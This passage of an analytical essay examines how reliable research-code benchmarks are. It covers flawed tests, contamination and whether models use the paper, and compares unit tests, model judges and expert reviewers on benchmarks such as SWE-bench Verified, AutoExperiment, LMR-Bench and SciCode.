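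In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests enforced details of the original solution that a correct solution didn't need. One problem was to write a tool that reads type hints in Python code. The tests imported a function from the original solution called `get_annotation`, which wasn't mentioned in the description, so a working solution that used another name crashed the tests. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that wasn't in the description. For example, the developers of a mathematics library had fixed three faults in one function at once. The description included only one of them, but the tests covered all three. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

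The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI picked because a strong model struggled with them, and bad tests are one reason a strong model struggles. Even if none of the other 362 problems had flaws, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 16.4%, already above the 5–10% that Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives as an earlier estimate of the benchmark's error rate. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

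Bad tests affect some models more than others, because a test that requires an unstated detail can favour a model that has seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning shows that it knew of the parameter from the project's later release.

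OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark, but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, including tasks with tests that are too lenient as well as too strict. A separate audit, reported in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15–24% of tasks are unsolvable, some because their tests require exact class names.

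Like the false-pass rates, these figures don't apply directly to research code. Research benchmarks usually give the model the function's name and inputs. This should prevent failures like the `get_annotation` one, but it doesn't prevent failures caused by behaviour that the task description doesn't specify.

### What benchmark builders can do

The simplest remedy is to state the hidden details in the prompt. Telling the agent to average a loss function over the batch removes the ambiguity and reveals very little of the solution, but mentioning the layer's missing sigmoid alongside the paper's formula gives nearly the whole answer. Supplying every detail also changes what the benchmark measures, because choosing sensible values for things a paper omits is part of reimplementing it. Benchmark builders can report scores both with and without the details, as Xiang and colleagues did for three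 models, but someone still has to find the details by comparing each paper with its code line by line.

When a GeoCodeBench function had more than one correct implementation, Li and colleagues similarly either added constraints to the template or relaxed the tests. Relaxing a test can let wrong code through. For example, a test that accepts any loss proportional to the reference's will pass both the sum and the average, but also a loss that is half what it should be.

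Builders can also write several references and accept a candidate that matches any of them. The candidate should have to match the same reference on every input. Otherwise, code that averages some batches and sums others would pass. This method adds no hints to the prompt, but the number of references doubles with each independent two-way choice, so three choices need 8 references and ten need 1,024. The method also works only for alternatives that the builder thought of, and each extra reference is another one that wrong code might match on a small set of inputs. It is probably best for one or two well-known ambiguities, such as whether a variance divides by n or n − 1.

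Asking the paper's authors to review the tests should help in a different way, because they know which details of the code are essential to the method and which are incidental. They can also say whether the paper or the code is right when the two disagree. But reviewing takes up their time, and people who know a piece of code well may not notice some of the choices in it.

Reviewers seem to do better when they have failed solutions to look at, judging by the history of SWE-bench Verified. In 2024, three experts reviewed each problem but missed dozens of flawed tasks. OpenAI found them two years later by starting with the problems that a strong model kept failing, though this audit also used more reviewers. For SWE-Bench Pro, an automated filter examined models' attempts along with the instructions and tests, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents that could run the code then investigated those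 tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and five engineers separately reviewed each one. The agent-assisted review judged 200 tasks broken and the engineers 249. A builder of research benchmarks could start with even less effort by looking for tasks on which several models' solutions agree with one another but not with the reference.

Reviewers who examine only rejected code will find false failures but no false passes, so their corrections can only raise the scores. To avoid this bias, they would also need to examine a sample of passing code.

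## Does a pass show that the model used the paper?

A model can pass an equivalence test without using the paper. Suppose a benchmark masks the Huber loss. The model may read the formula in the paper, or it may work it out from the rest of the repository, perhaps from a plotting script that draws the same curve. It may also have learned the formula in training, since the formula dates from 1964 and appears in many textbooks and code libraries. The code can be identical in each case, so a pass doesn't show where the model got the formula.

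How a model passes matters to anyone who wants help with a paper that came out last week. A model that passes by reading the paper should do about as well on the new one. A model that infers code from the rest of the project will do well only if someone has already written most of it, and a model that relies on recalling published code won't have any for this paper.

### Taking the paper away

One way to find out is to run the same tasks with and without the paper. *ResearchCodeBench* reports that the paper raised the scores of the strongest models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, by up to 30 percentage points. No model reached 40% with the paper, so a model that gained 30 points must have scored under 10% without it, and most of its score depended on the paper. Smaller models gained almost nothing or did slightly worse, perhaps because the long text distracted them.

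Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025), in *From Reproduction to Replication*, got a very different result. Their benchmark, AutoExperiment, removes functions from a repository and has an agent rewrite them and rerun the paper's experiments. With one function missing, an agent using GPT-4o solved 30 of 85 tasks (35.3%) with the paper and 29 (34.1%) without it. A sample this small could miss a moderate effect. If we treat the two runs as independent, a 95% confidence interval for the gain from having the paper runs from about −13 to +16 points, well short of a 30-point gain.

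Kim and colleagues looked at the agent's work and found that the agent could often infer the missing function from other functions in the codebase. It also tended to imitate the surrounding code more than it followed the paper. Removing the code hurt performance more than removing the paper. In a smaller test, agents solved 36.1% of tasks with all the code in view and 13.9% when they could not retrieve any.

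When Kim and colleagues removed more functions at once, scores fell faster without the paper and reached zero by four functions. They conclude that the paper matters more as the code provides fewer hints. The zero is weak evidence for this conclusion, though the conclusion is plausible. An agent that writes one function correctly 34.1% of the time would write four correctly only about 1.4% of the time, even if each one stayed equally easy. It would then have about a one-in-four chance of solving none of 100 tasks. Scores with the paper were also low by then, and had already dropped to 8.5% at two functions.

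For GeoCodeBench, Li and colleagues tested models with the full paper, with the text up to the end of the method section, and with no paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 did best with the shortened text, while Qwen3-Coder-480B and Doubao-Seed-1.6 benefited from the full paper. GPT-5, the best model on the benchmark, scored about the same in all three conditions, so it presumably didn't need the paper for most of the tests it passed. Each model answered each question only once per condition, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

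The effect of more text also depended on the type of function. It helped little with standard geometry and optics, which models already know from elsewhere. Results on functions specific to a paper varied much more with the amount of text, and models generally did best on them with the shortened version. Li and colleagues attribute the drop with full papers to distracting material and inconsistent formatting.

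Cutting the text can also remove something the model needs. One task was to cover a triangular mesh with soft ellipsoids that are almost perfectly flat and lie along the surface. A model got most of this design right when it had the full paper, but with the shortened text it used more generic ellipsoids, which in some versions were too thick or even round.

### Why the results differ

It helps to split the effect of the paper into parts. Let r be the share of tasks a model solves without the paper. Let u be the share of the remaining tasks that it solves once it has the paper, and h the share of its earlier successes that it loses because the paper distracts it. The gain from the paper is then

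(1 − r)u − rh.

Hints in the code and familiar methods both raise r, so the paper can add less. A stronger model should have a higher u and a lower h. If u is close to zero, as it may be for a small model, the paper can only do harm.

The designs of ResearchCodeBench and AutoExperiment can explain their difference in r. ResearchCodeBench masks the lines that contain a paper's new idea, and a model that gained 30 points had an r below 10%. AutoExperiment masks functions that the experiments depend on, and some of these are probably routine. Its agents can also explore the whole repository and debug their code.

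Hints account for the 29 AutoExperiment tasks that GPT-4o solved without the paper, but they can't explain why the paper produced a net gain of only one task when 56 remained. On ResearchCodeBench, by contrast, the model with the 30-point gain must have had a u of about a third, assuming the paper didn't make it fail anything it would otherwise have solved.

One likely reason is that GPT-4o is a weaker model, released in 2024 without the extended reasoning of o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. The length of the paper doesn't seem to have been the main problem, because GPT-4o did not do significantly better when Kim and colleagues picked out the relevant passages by hand. Some failures also had little to do with the method. In the run that Kim and colleagues describe, the agent's first version crashed because some of its data was on the graphics processor and some was not, and a paper would not explain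 how to fix that.

GPT-5's result shows that a strong model doesn't always do better with the paper, perhaps because it can already write many of GeoCodeBench's general functions without it. None of the three experiments ran the same models on the same tasks while varying one factor at a time, which would be needed to separate the effects of novelty, hints and model strength.

Newer models can do well with only a paper's abstract. In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 hours, the training data, and either the abstract or the full paper to rebuild published biology tools. They scored each tool by its performance, so the agents were free to use a different method from the published one. For ProteinMPNN, which designs protein sequences, Claude Opus 5 averaged 101% of the released tool's score with only the abstract and 109.5% with the full paper. The other three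 agents gained 5 to 9 points from the full paper, but each had only three attempts per condition and their results overlapped.

ProteinMPNN's paper and code have been public since 2022, so the agents may have remembered them. Muthupandiyan and colleagues searched the agents' transcripts for signs of recall and compared their code with the original. They found moderate evidence of memorisation but could not tell how much it had helped. Another tool in the study has never had public code, and all four agents matched it from the abstract alone. But its score measures only whether the molecules it generates are chemically valid, which was evidently easy to achieve.

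*Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026) had Claude Opus 5 build simple predictive models for nine published studies. Removing the text of each study's paper lowered the median score only from 0.88 to 0.83, while removing the training data as well eventually lowered it to 0.17. As with AutoExperiment, the model could get most of the information it needed from sources other than the paper.

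### Had the models seen the answers?

Recall is most worrying when a model's training data included the benchmark's own answers, a problem called *contamination*. To check for it, Hua and colleagues compared the dates of ResearchCodeBench's 20 repositories with the dates when the models' training data ended. Thirteen repositories began after January 2025, the latest known training cutoff among the models tested. Every model scored lower on those thirteen than on the full benchmark.

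This comparison understates the gap between the seven older papers and the thirteen newer ones, because the full benchmark includes both groups. If each paper contributes the same number of masked lines, the gap is 20/7 times the reported drop, or nearly three times. For example, if the score fell from 37% on the full benchmark to 33% on the newer papers, the model would have scored about 44% on the older ones.

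That looks like contamination, but the newer papers may just be harder. They may have longer formulas, use less common libraries or build on recent work that is rare in the models' training data. With only seven papers in one group and thirteen in the other, a few unusually hard papers would be enough to produce a gap.

Testing a model that could not have seen any of the 20 repositories would help to settle this. The oldest repository dates from December 2023 or later, and *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) puts the cutoff of one version of GPT-4o at around October 2023. If such a model also does worse on the thirteen newer papers, having seen the answers to the older ones can't explain the difference.

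The study uses the opposite kind of control, a model trained after every problem had appeared. This model could have seen all the problems, so if it does worse on the newer ones, they are probably harder. Suppose the suspected model scores 12 points lower on the newer problems and the control scores 8 points lower. Contamination then explains at most about 4 points, assuming that difficulty affects both models equally. The study applied this method to programming contests and bases its claim of leakage on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its further tests on other models did not establish leakage.

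A repository can also contain code older than its start date, because researchers often copy from earlier projects. *BenchChecker* (2026) tested three models on 580 repositories created after the models' reported cutoffs. It reports strong signs of memorisation in about 15% of them, though its counts come to 12–14%. Its statistical threshold could flag up to 5% by chance, but a sizeable number would remain. So even ResearchCodeBench's thirteen newer repositories may contain some code that the models had seen.

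### The tasks are no longer new

Current models could have trained on all thirteen of those repositories, whatever the repositories showed in 2025. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives a cutoff of June 2026 for all four of its latest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 30 April 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* gives March 2026, but warns that the model's knowledge of some subjects stops at January 2025.

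The original tasks in ResearchCodeBench, SciReplicate-Bench, LMR-Bench, GeoCodeBench and AutoExperiment all come from papers published in 2025 or earlier, so any of them could be in the training data of the latest Claude models and GPT-6 Astra. Only tasks that contributors later added to ResearchCodeBench could be newer than these models' training cutoffs.

A model may not remember everything published before its cutoff. In *Priced Guidance* (2026), Claude Opus 5 was given only the titles of 849 papers that had been popular on Hugging Face and had to describe each paper's problem, method and findings. Its recall was high for papers up to November 2025 and then fell sharply, about six months before the May 2026 cutoff that Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists for it. Its recall is probably worse for less popular papers, and remembering a paper's findings is much easier than remembering its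 code.

Even so, the papers behind ResearchCodeBench fall in the period that Opus 5 recalls well. Anyone repeating the paper-access experiments today can't be sure that withholding a paper makes the model work without it. If access to the paper raised a current model's score by only five points, the model might have inferred the code from the repository or recalled the paper from training. The 2025 result doesn't have this problem for the thirteen newest papers, at least for models with cutoffs before those papers appeared.

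### Keeping ahead of the training data

*TRACER* (2026) describes two common defences for code benchmarks, which are to keep the tasks out of public training data or to keep collecting new ones. *NotSoTiny* (2025), a benchmark for code that describes computer chips, takes the second approach. Its builders plan to add newly released designs regularly and drop older ones when necessary.

New research-code tasks would go out of date quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 with training data that runs to June, a gap of two to three months. A builder who wants to test such a model on unseen papers has to prepare and run the tasks within that time. A small team working at the pace of SciReplicate-Bench's annotators could do this, but would have to repeat the work for each new generation of models.

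Keeping tasks private is harder when they come from published papers, because the answer is already on GitHub. In *FrontierCS 2*, Mang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by requiring the agent to improve on the published code. They delete a paper's contribution from its repository, and the agent's replacement must meet thresholds based on the original's performance. In a video generation task, for instance, the replacement must take at most 96% of the original's running time with almost no loss of quality. An agent that reproduced the published code from memory would fail. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, passes 58% of its runs on the 48 public tasks, and Mang and colleagues are keeping more than 100 others private. But an agent can pass with its own method, so a pass doesn't show that it understood the paper's method.

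To test whether a model reads the paper, a builder could change the paper instead. For example, the builder could edit the text so that the Huber loss switches formulas at 2 instead of 1, and change the reference and the rest of the repository to match. For an error of 3, a model that follows the text will then return a loss of 4, while one that relies on memory will probably return the original 2.5. The change must be one a sensible researcher might have made, or a good model may take it for a misprint and correct it. None of the five benchmarks seems to include tasks like this, although changing a constant takes far less work than preparing a new paper.

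## Do the tests agree with experts and model judges?

An equivalence test checks only the code's outputs. An expert who reads the code may notice a mistake that no test input triggers, or recognise a valid approach that the reference doesn't use. A language model that grades code by reading it is called a *model judge*, and is much cheaper than an expert. The three methods often give different verdicts in the studies that compare them, so a benchmark builder can't simply pick the cheapest.

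### Three verdicts on LMR-Bench

Yan and colleagues graded the same LMR-Bench outputs with tests, a model judge and human experts. The judge received the task instruction, the reference and the candidate, but not the paper, and it didn't run the code. It sorted each candidate into one of three groups: flawed logic, sound logic with implementation mistakes, or completely correct. Human annotators with research experience used the same groups and took about ten minutes per candidate. The published percentages correspond to these counts out of 28 tasks.

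| | Passed every test | Completely correct, by the judge | Completely correct, by humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11 | 5 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12 | 2 | 9 |
| o4-mini | 12 | 7 | 10 |
| OpenHands with GPT-4o | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| OpenHands with GPT-4.1 | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| OpenHands with o4-mini | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| All 168 outputs | 61 | 31 | 52 |

Yan and colleagues think the judge accepted so little because it favours code that resembles the reference. They say humans are more open to an unfamiliar approach that looks plausible, sometimes even when its output is wrong.

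The first claim is plausible because the judge's prompt requires it to compare the output with the reference and look for "subtle deviations". Without the paper, it is hard for the judge to tell which deviations the method allows. But a strict judge may also catch real mistakes that three tests per task miss. At least ten of GPT-4.1's outputs passed the tests but were rejected by the judge, and someone would have to examine them to find out which explanation is right.

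The table gives less support to the claim that the human annotators were too generous. If they were, they should have accepted more code than the tests did, but they accepted less in four of the six rows. Their generosity may show up instead in the middle group, where they put 39 outputs and the judge put 27.

Yan and colleagues also write that unit tests "achieve the highest accuracy", but the table shows only that the tests accepted the most code. A test that accepted everything would score even higher on that measure.

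Two methods can produce the same total without agreeing on individual tasks. OpenHands with GPT-4.1 passed the tests on nine of the 28 tasks, and humans called nine of its outputs completely correct. These could be the same nine tasks, but if the two sets don't overlap at all, the tests and the humans agree on only 10 tasks, all of them failures.

Where the test and annotator totals differ, the two must disagree on some outputs. The annotators did not consider at least three of GPT-4.1's twelve passing outputs completely correct, so these may be false passes. They accepted eleven outputs from OpenHands with o4-mini, at least one of which had failed a test. That could be a false failure, or the annotators could have missed a bug. With only 28 tasks, none of the differences between the test and annotator totals is statistically significant.

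The choice of grader even affects whether the agent seems to help. OpenHands made all three models worse according to the tests, but it made GPT-4.1 and o4-mini better according to the judge and made almost no difference according to the humans.

### Agreement beyond chance

Yan and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with the humans' on individual outputs. They report that the verdicts were the same in 62.5% of cases and opposite in 9.5%, which would be 105 and 16 of the 168 outputs. Later in the same discussion, they put agreement at more than 70% without explaining the difference. They may have given half credit when the verdicts were one group apart, which would produce 76.5%, but this is only a guess.

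Even 62.5% sounds better than it is. The judge found flawed logic in 110 outputs and the humans in 77, so they would often have agreed by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected from graders who use each group equally often but assign outputs at random, then

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For LMR-Bench, c is about 0.39 and kappa is about 0.38, which is fairly low.

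Raw agreement can also improve a lot while kappa barely changes. *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026) compares a judge's and an expert's verdicts on whether a document matches a program. Between the first and last rounds of an iterative process, agreement rose from 77.5% to 90.8%, but kappa rose only from 0.63 to 0.65. By the last round most items belonged to one group, so chance would have produced 74% agreement.

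Judges seem to do better when the question is narrow. In *ProjDevBench* (2026), a judge deciding whether submissions broke explicit rules matched the experts' majority 85.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. *SA-Bench* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.5 to check generated code against single claims from a paper, such as one formula or setting. Its judgments matched human assessments on about 87% of 200 claims, but the humans were verifying scores the judge had already given, which probably made them more likely to agree.

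Experts don't always agree with one another either. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), three experts sorted 60 code review comments into bugs, valid suggestions and noise. Pairs of experts agreed on 48% to 75% of the comments, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with one of the experts on 72%. On LMR-Bench, two of the four annotators disagreed with the judge more often than the others did, mainly on particular papers, so some of that disagreement may come from the annotators or from ambiguous tasks.

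### Understanding an algorithm or describing it

Xiang and colleagues' score for understanding, which they call *reasoning graph accuracy*, compares the steps in a model's comments with those in a reference graph. It depends more on the content of the comments than on what the code does. The model is instructed to explain the reasoning taken from the paper and leave out implementation details. GPT-4o then pairs up steps that do the same job, using only the paper's description of the algorithm and the two lists of comments. The code affects the score only through the links between steps, which count as matched if the model's version connects the same steps, and through the weights, which come from the reference.

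Suppose the reference computes the DPO loss in three steps. It compares each answer's log-probability under the two models, subtracts one result from the other to get d, and computes −log σ(βd). If a candidate divides by β instead of multiplying, the comment on its last step could still be "apply the logistic loss to the scaled difference", which fits both versions. Every step and link would match, so the candidate would get full marks for understanding but fail any good test.

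The measure is lenient in other ways too. The score reflects only how much of the reference appears in the candidate, so an extra step that ruins the result doesn't lower it. A model can also earn credit by paraphrasing the paper's description in its comments, regardless of what its code does.

This weakens the conclusion Xiang and colleagues draw from the results without tools, where the average score was 0.731 but almost no code passed. Most of those outputs also had syntax errors, and code that can't run is weak evidence of whether the model understood the method.

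The results with the Sci-Reproducer tools are more informative, because about half of the outputs had no such error and still failed. Across the eight model configurations, the correlation between reasoning graph accuracy and the share of tasks solved is almost exactly zero. At high effort, o3-mini had the best graph score (0.810) and solved the fewest tasks (16). Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 39 with a score of 0.794. Eight configurations are too few to rule out a relationship, but one would expect some correlation if graph accuracy measured the understanding needed to write correct code.

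The graph score has some meaning. When Xiang and colleagues gave three of the models the details missing from the papers, all three models' scores rose, by 0.04 to 0.06. A high score probably shows that a model can list roughly the right steps in the right order, which is part of understanding an algorithm, but it can't show that the model has the right formula at each step.

The human verdicts on LMR-Bench also count against the idea that models mostly understand what to implement and fail only in coding it. Annotators found flawed logic in 77 outputs, and sound logic with a faulty implementation in 39. This evidence is only suggestive, because the tasks and most of the models were different.

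### Would maintainers accept the code?

Evidence on how tests compare with expert review is better outside research code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a small study on two open-source projects. For its *Research Update* (2025), reviewers examined 15 attempts by an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Four had passed the project's tests and 11 had failed. The reviewers found the core functionality missing or wrong in all 11 failures and in one of the passes. The reviewers and the tests therefore agreed in 14 of the 15 cases on whether the code did its job.

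Yet none of the 15 was ready to merge into the project. Even the attempts that passed had problems such as inadequate tests, missing documentation or poor formatting, and METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix them.

In a larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written patches (proposed code changes) and 47 of the original human patches, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had merged all 47.

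METR used that 68% to estimate how much of the disagreement came from the reviewers' inconsistency. Before any adjustment, the models' scores averaged 34.9 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under the tests. Dividing the maintainers' acceptance rates by 0.68 reduced the gap to 24.2 points. Even then, maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that had passed the tests. The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as hard on a good AI patch as on a good human one, but they may have recognised some of the human patches.

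We can't treat that half as a false-pass rate. Some rejections were for bugs or breaking other code, but others were for style. Style matters less when a researcher only wants to know whether a masked segment implements a paper's method. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and they had no chance to respond to feedback as a human contributor would.

METR also looked for false failures. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches, from 27 tasks, that had failed the tests, and found a valid patch for only one task (3.7%). This is far below the share of flawed tests in OpenAI's audit, but OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing. METR's sample wasn't random either, and even if it had been, the true rate could be as high as 19%.

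Maintainers can also accept code that doesn't work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines 30 merged fixes that coding agents wrote to make software faster. Nine produced no significant improvement or made the software slower. A reviewer who doesn't run the code can easily miss this.

Some benchmark builders therefore combine the methods. In Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, maintainers define what they would merge, and the benchmark grades code with unit tests and rubrics. The maintainers spend more than 40 hours on each task, compared with a little over four for SciReplicate-Bench.

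### Grading errors and stronger models

Tests can seem to agree well with experts until models get good enough to expose the tests' flaws. CORE-Bench gives an agent a paper's code and asks it to run the experiments and answer questions about the results. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* describes how the benchmark's developers checked the automatic grades of Claude Opus 4.5, running in Claude Code, in December 2025. Grading problems had affected eight tasks, and the developers judged the model's answers correct on all eight. They also removed one task that nobody could reproduce any more. With both changes, the score rose from 78% to 95%.

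The tolerance caused some of the errors. The developers had run each experiment three times and accepted answers within a range based on the variation between runs. When the three results were identical, the range had no width, so an answer failed if it had even a tiny rounding difference. Other tasks had more than one valid interpretation. Few of these problems were apparent when the best agents scored around 20%.

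When tests wrongly reject valid solutions, the share of recorded failures that are false rises with the model's ability. If the tests for 10% of tasks reject every valid solution, about 2% of recorded failures are false for a model that can solve 20% of the tasks, and about two-thirds are false for a model that can solve 95%. Yan and colleagues compared the three methods on models from 2024 and 2025 that passed fewer than half of the tasks. The same tests could be wrong about a much larger share of a current model's failures.

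Expert review is also useful for results that match. *ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng et al., 2026) had agents rerun published experiments and compared their results with five human runs. An agent could have copied a matching number from the paper or measured something else, so an AI auditor traced each number back to the code and logs that produced it. A second reviewer tried to refute any violation the auditor reported.

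## Does passing each part mean the whole method is right?

A masked-segment test covers a small part of a project, and the authors' code does everything else. An agent that implements a paper from scratch has to write all the code. The left column of this table lists what a typical test supplies, and the right column gives a mistake an agent could make if it wrote that part itself.

| Supplied by the authors' code | A possible mistake |
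|---|---|
| File structure | Two scripts contain copies of the same function, and the agent fixes a bug in only one |
| Interfaces between functions | One function returns log-probabilities and the next expects probabilities |
| Data processing | The same photograph ends up in both the training set and the test set |
| Hyperparameters | The learning rate is ten times too high |
| Training loop | The loop never clears old gradients, so each step repeats part of the last one |
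| Evaluation | The script saves ten versions of the model and reports the one with the best test score |

Passing the tests for each part does not guarantee that the whole method is right. If every function behaved exactly like its reference on every valid input, replacing them all at once would leave the project working as before. But a benchmark tests only a sample of inputs, allows small numerical differences and masks only some of the functions. An agent that starts from an empty folder also chooses its own functions, so there may be no reference to compare them with.

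### A correct loss function in a wrong experiment

Suppose a paper fits a linear model with 50 weights to 100 training examples, then measures its average squared error on 100 test examples. The data contain random noise with a variance of 1, so no model can average an error below 1 on new data. If the inputs are independent and normally distributed, a model with p weights and n training examples has an expected error of

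1 + p/(n − p − 1) on new data and 1 − p/n on its own training data.

The correct experiment should therefore report an error of about 1 + 50/49, or 2.02.

Now suppose an agent writes the whole project. Its loss function is right, but its data-loading code adds the test examples to the training set. The model trains on all 200 examples, and the script then measures its error on 100 of them. The expected error is 1 − 50/200, or 0.75, which is lower than any model could achieve on new data. This model's error on new data would be about 1.34.

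An equivalence test of the loss function would pass even if the data split had a leak, because the function returns the right loss for whatever predictions it receives. An agent can't introduce this leak on a benchmark that masks only the loss function, since the authors' code splits the data. Running the whole experiment and comparing the final number with the authors' result would expose the leak, unless their code had the same one.

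### Masking several functions at once

AutoExperiment runs whole experiments. Kim and colleagues chose four papers that other researchers had replicated for the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge. They picked 85 functions from the papers' repositories. The functions average 26 lines, and the experiments could not run without them. Each task removes one to five functions from one repository. The agent gets the paper with its numerical results deleted, the remaining code and a command that runs the experiments. It passes if every number it reports is within 5% of what the original code produces.

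The models, from 2024 and early 2025, did much worse with two functions missing than with one. The middle column of this table shows the one-function score squared, which is the expected two-function score if success on each function were independent of success on the other.

| | One function missing | Two missing, if independent | Two missing, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.5% | 13.3% | 9.6% |
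| GPT-4o | 35.3% | 12.5% | 8.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.8% | 10.1% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.1% | 7.3% | 2.1% |

By five functions, most of the models solved almost nothing.

All four models scored lower than independence predicts, but the evidence for a real shortfall is weak. Kim and colleagues tested 94 pairs of functions, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 9.6% is 9 pairs, while independence predicts 12 or 13. Chance could easily produce that gap. The four models also attempted the same pairs, so an unusually hard set would have lowered all their scores.

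### Why two functions might be harder than one, twice

The independence prediction already allows for the larger number of experiments in tasks with two missing functions, so the increase doesn't explain the shortfall. Tasks average 6.08 experiments with one function missing and 8.69 with two, and one wrong number is enough to fail a task. But two separate one-function tasks involve about 12 experiments in total, and a pair involves fewer because some experiments use both functions.

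If each function would pass on its own, the only new risk comes from the experiments they share. Small errors can build up there. If each function raises a result by 3%, each passes alone, but together they raise it by 6.1% and fail. (Errors in opposite directions can also cancel, so that two faulty functions pass together.)

The extra experiments may have done more harm by using up the agent's budget. Each run was limited to 50 actions, 30 minutes and $1 in model fees. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs averaged $0.90 and GPT-4o mini's averaged 23.9 minutes, which left little money or time to write a second function and run more experiments. Removing a second function also removes code the agent could have imitated, and agents on this benchmark relied heavily on the surrounding code.

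The 13.3% prediction is unreliable because both functions in a pair come from the same paper, so the result depends on how the solved functions are spread across papers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 31 of the 85 functions. Suppose it solved 8 in each of three papers and 7 in the fourth, and that it solves a pair whenever it can solve both functions separately. It would then solve 105 of the 977 possible pairs, or 10.7%, which is close to its actual score even though this calculation assumes that combining functions adds no difficulty. If most of the 31 came from one paper, the prediction would be much higher.

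One paper also accounts for a larger share of the tasks as they get harder. It supplies 33 of the 85 functions, but 54% of the possible pairs and 86% of the possible sets of five. Sets of five drawn at random therefore mostly test how well an agent can work in that paper's repository.

### Shortened experiments

Kim and colleagues shortened the original experiments that would take too long to run hundreds of times. One shortened version trains an image model for a single pass over 10 images. To see whether this changed the verdicts, they graded 92 of GPT-4o's attempts at one-function tasks with both the short and the full experiments. About 96% of the attempts that passed the short experiments also passed the full ones (precision 0.959), and about 95% of the attempts that passed the full experiments also passed the short ones (recall 0.949).

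That is close agreement, but it may not hold for the harder tasks, because precision falls when fewer attempts are correct. Of the 92 attempts, 49 were correct, and the figures imply that about 2 of the 43 wrong ones passed the short version. If wrong attempts passed at the same rate when only 10% of attempts were correct, about 30% of the passes would be false. But two cases are too few to estimate the rate well, and mistakes in two functions at once may be easier to catch.

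### SciCode's parts and wholes

On SciCode, models solved more whole problems than multiplying their subproblem pass rates would predict. To build the benchmark, Tian, Gao and colleagues (2024) had scientists turn scripts from their own work into 80 problems and divide each into subproblems. The model writes one function per subproblem, and solves the main problem only if every function passes and the combined program works. The test set has 65 main problems and 288 subproblems.

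The best model in 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 26.0% of the subproblems and 4.6% of the main problems, or three of 65. Main problems had an average of 4.4 subproblems each. If success on each subproblem were independent of success on the others, the model would have solved about 0.3% of the main problems (0.26 to the power of 4.4), and so probably none of the 65.

Part of the difference comes from using the average number of subproblems. Problems vary in length, with up to 15 subproblems, and the short ones are much easier to finish. If one problem has a single subproblem and another has seven, the average is four, and 0.26⁴ is 0.5%. But the model has a 26% chance of solving the short problem and almost no chance of solving the long one, so its expected score across the two is 13%.

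Successes also tend to cluster within problems, because a model may get every step right or every step wrong depending on how well it knows the field and understands the physics. If a model solved everything in 5% of the problems and 22% of the subproblems in the rest, it would score about 26% on subproblems and at least 5% on main problems.

For two parts A and B, the exact relationship is

P(both right) = P(A right) × P(B right) + Cov(A, B).

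The covariance is positive if the parts tend to succeed together and negative if success on one makes success on the other less likely. Without knowing the covariance, we can only give a range for the chance that both parts are right. If each has a 36.5% pass rate, that chance could be anything from 0 to 36.5%. The range is much narrower for reliable parts. With ten parts that are each right 99% of the time, the whole is right between 90% and 99% of the time.

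### SciCode in 2026

Current models are in that narrower range, at least on the repaired benchmark. Hu and colleagues, who corrected SciCode's faulty tests and descriptions, ran twelve models on both versions in June and July 2026. On the original, the models solved 45–60% of subproblems and 9–27% of main problems. On the corrected version, they solved 84–98% of subproblems and 69–92% of main problems.

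The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed only 5 of the 287 subproblems in the corrected version. Each failure was in a different main problem, so the model failed 5 of the 64 main problems and scored 92.2%. If subproblem failures were independent, the expected score would be about 93%.

The two scores can rank models differently, even near the top. Gemini 3.5 Flash solved more subproblems than GPT-5.5 (279 against 273) but fewer main problems (56 against 58). GPT-5.5's 14 failed subproblems fell in six main problems, while Gemini's eight were each in a different one.

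These models also had background notes written by scientists. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.0% of subproblems and 4.6% of main problems without the notes, and 35.4% and 12.3% with them. GPT-5.5 solved 82.6% of subproblems and 65.6% of main problems on the corrected version without notes. Some of the improvement since 2024 therefore comes from the corrections, but the best main-problem score on the original tests, with notes, still more than doubled, to 26.6%.

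A faulty test damages the score for whole problems far more than the score for subproblems. If one of a problem's five tests rejects every solution, a perfect model still gets 80% of the subproblems but can never solve the problem. Hu and colleagues used the corrected tests to regrade the code that models had written for the original benchmark. A preview version of DeepSeek V4 Flash rose from 130 to 160 solved subproblems and from 6 to 19 solved problems.

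### The case for narrow tests

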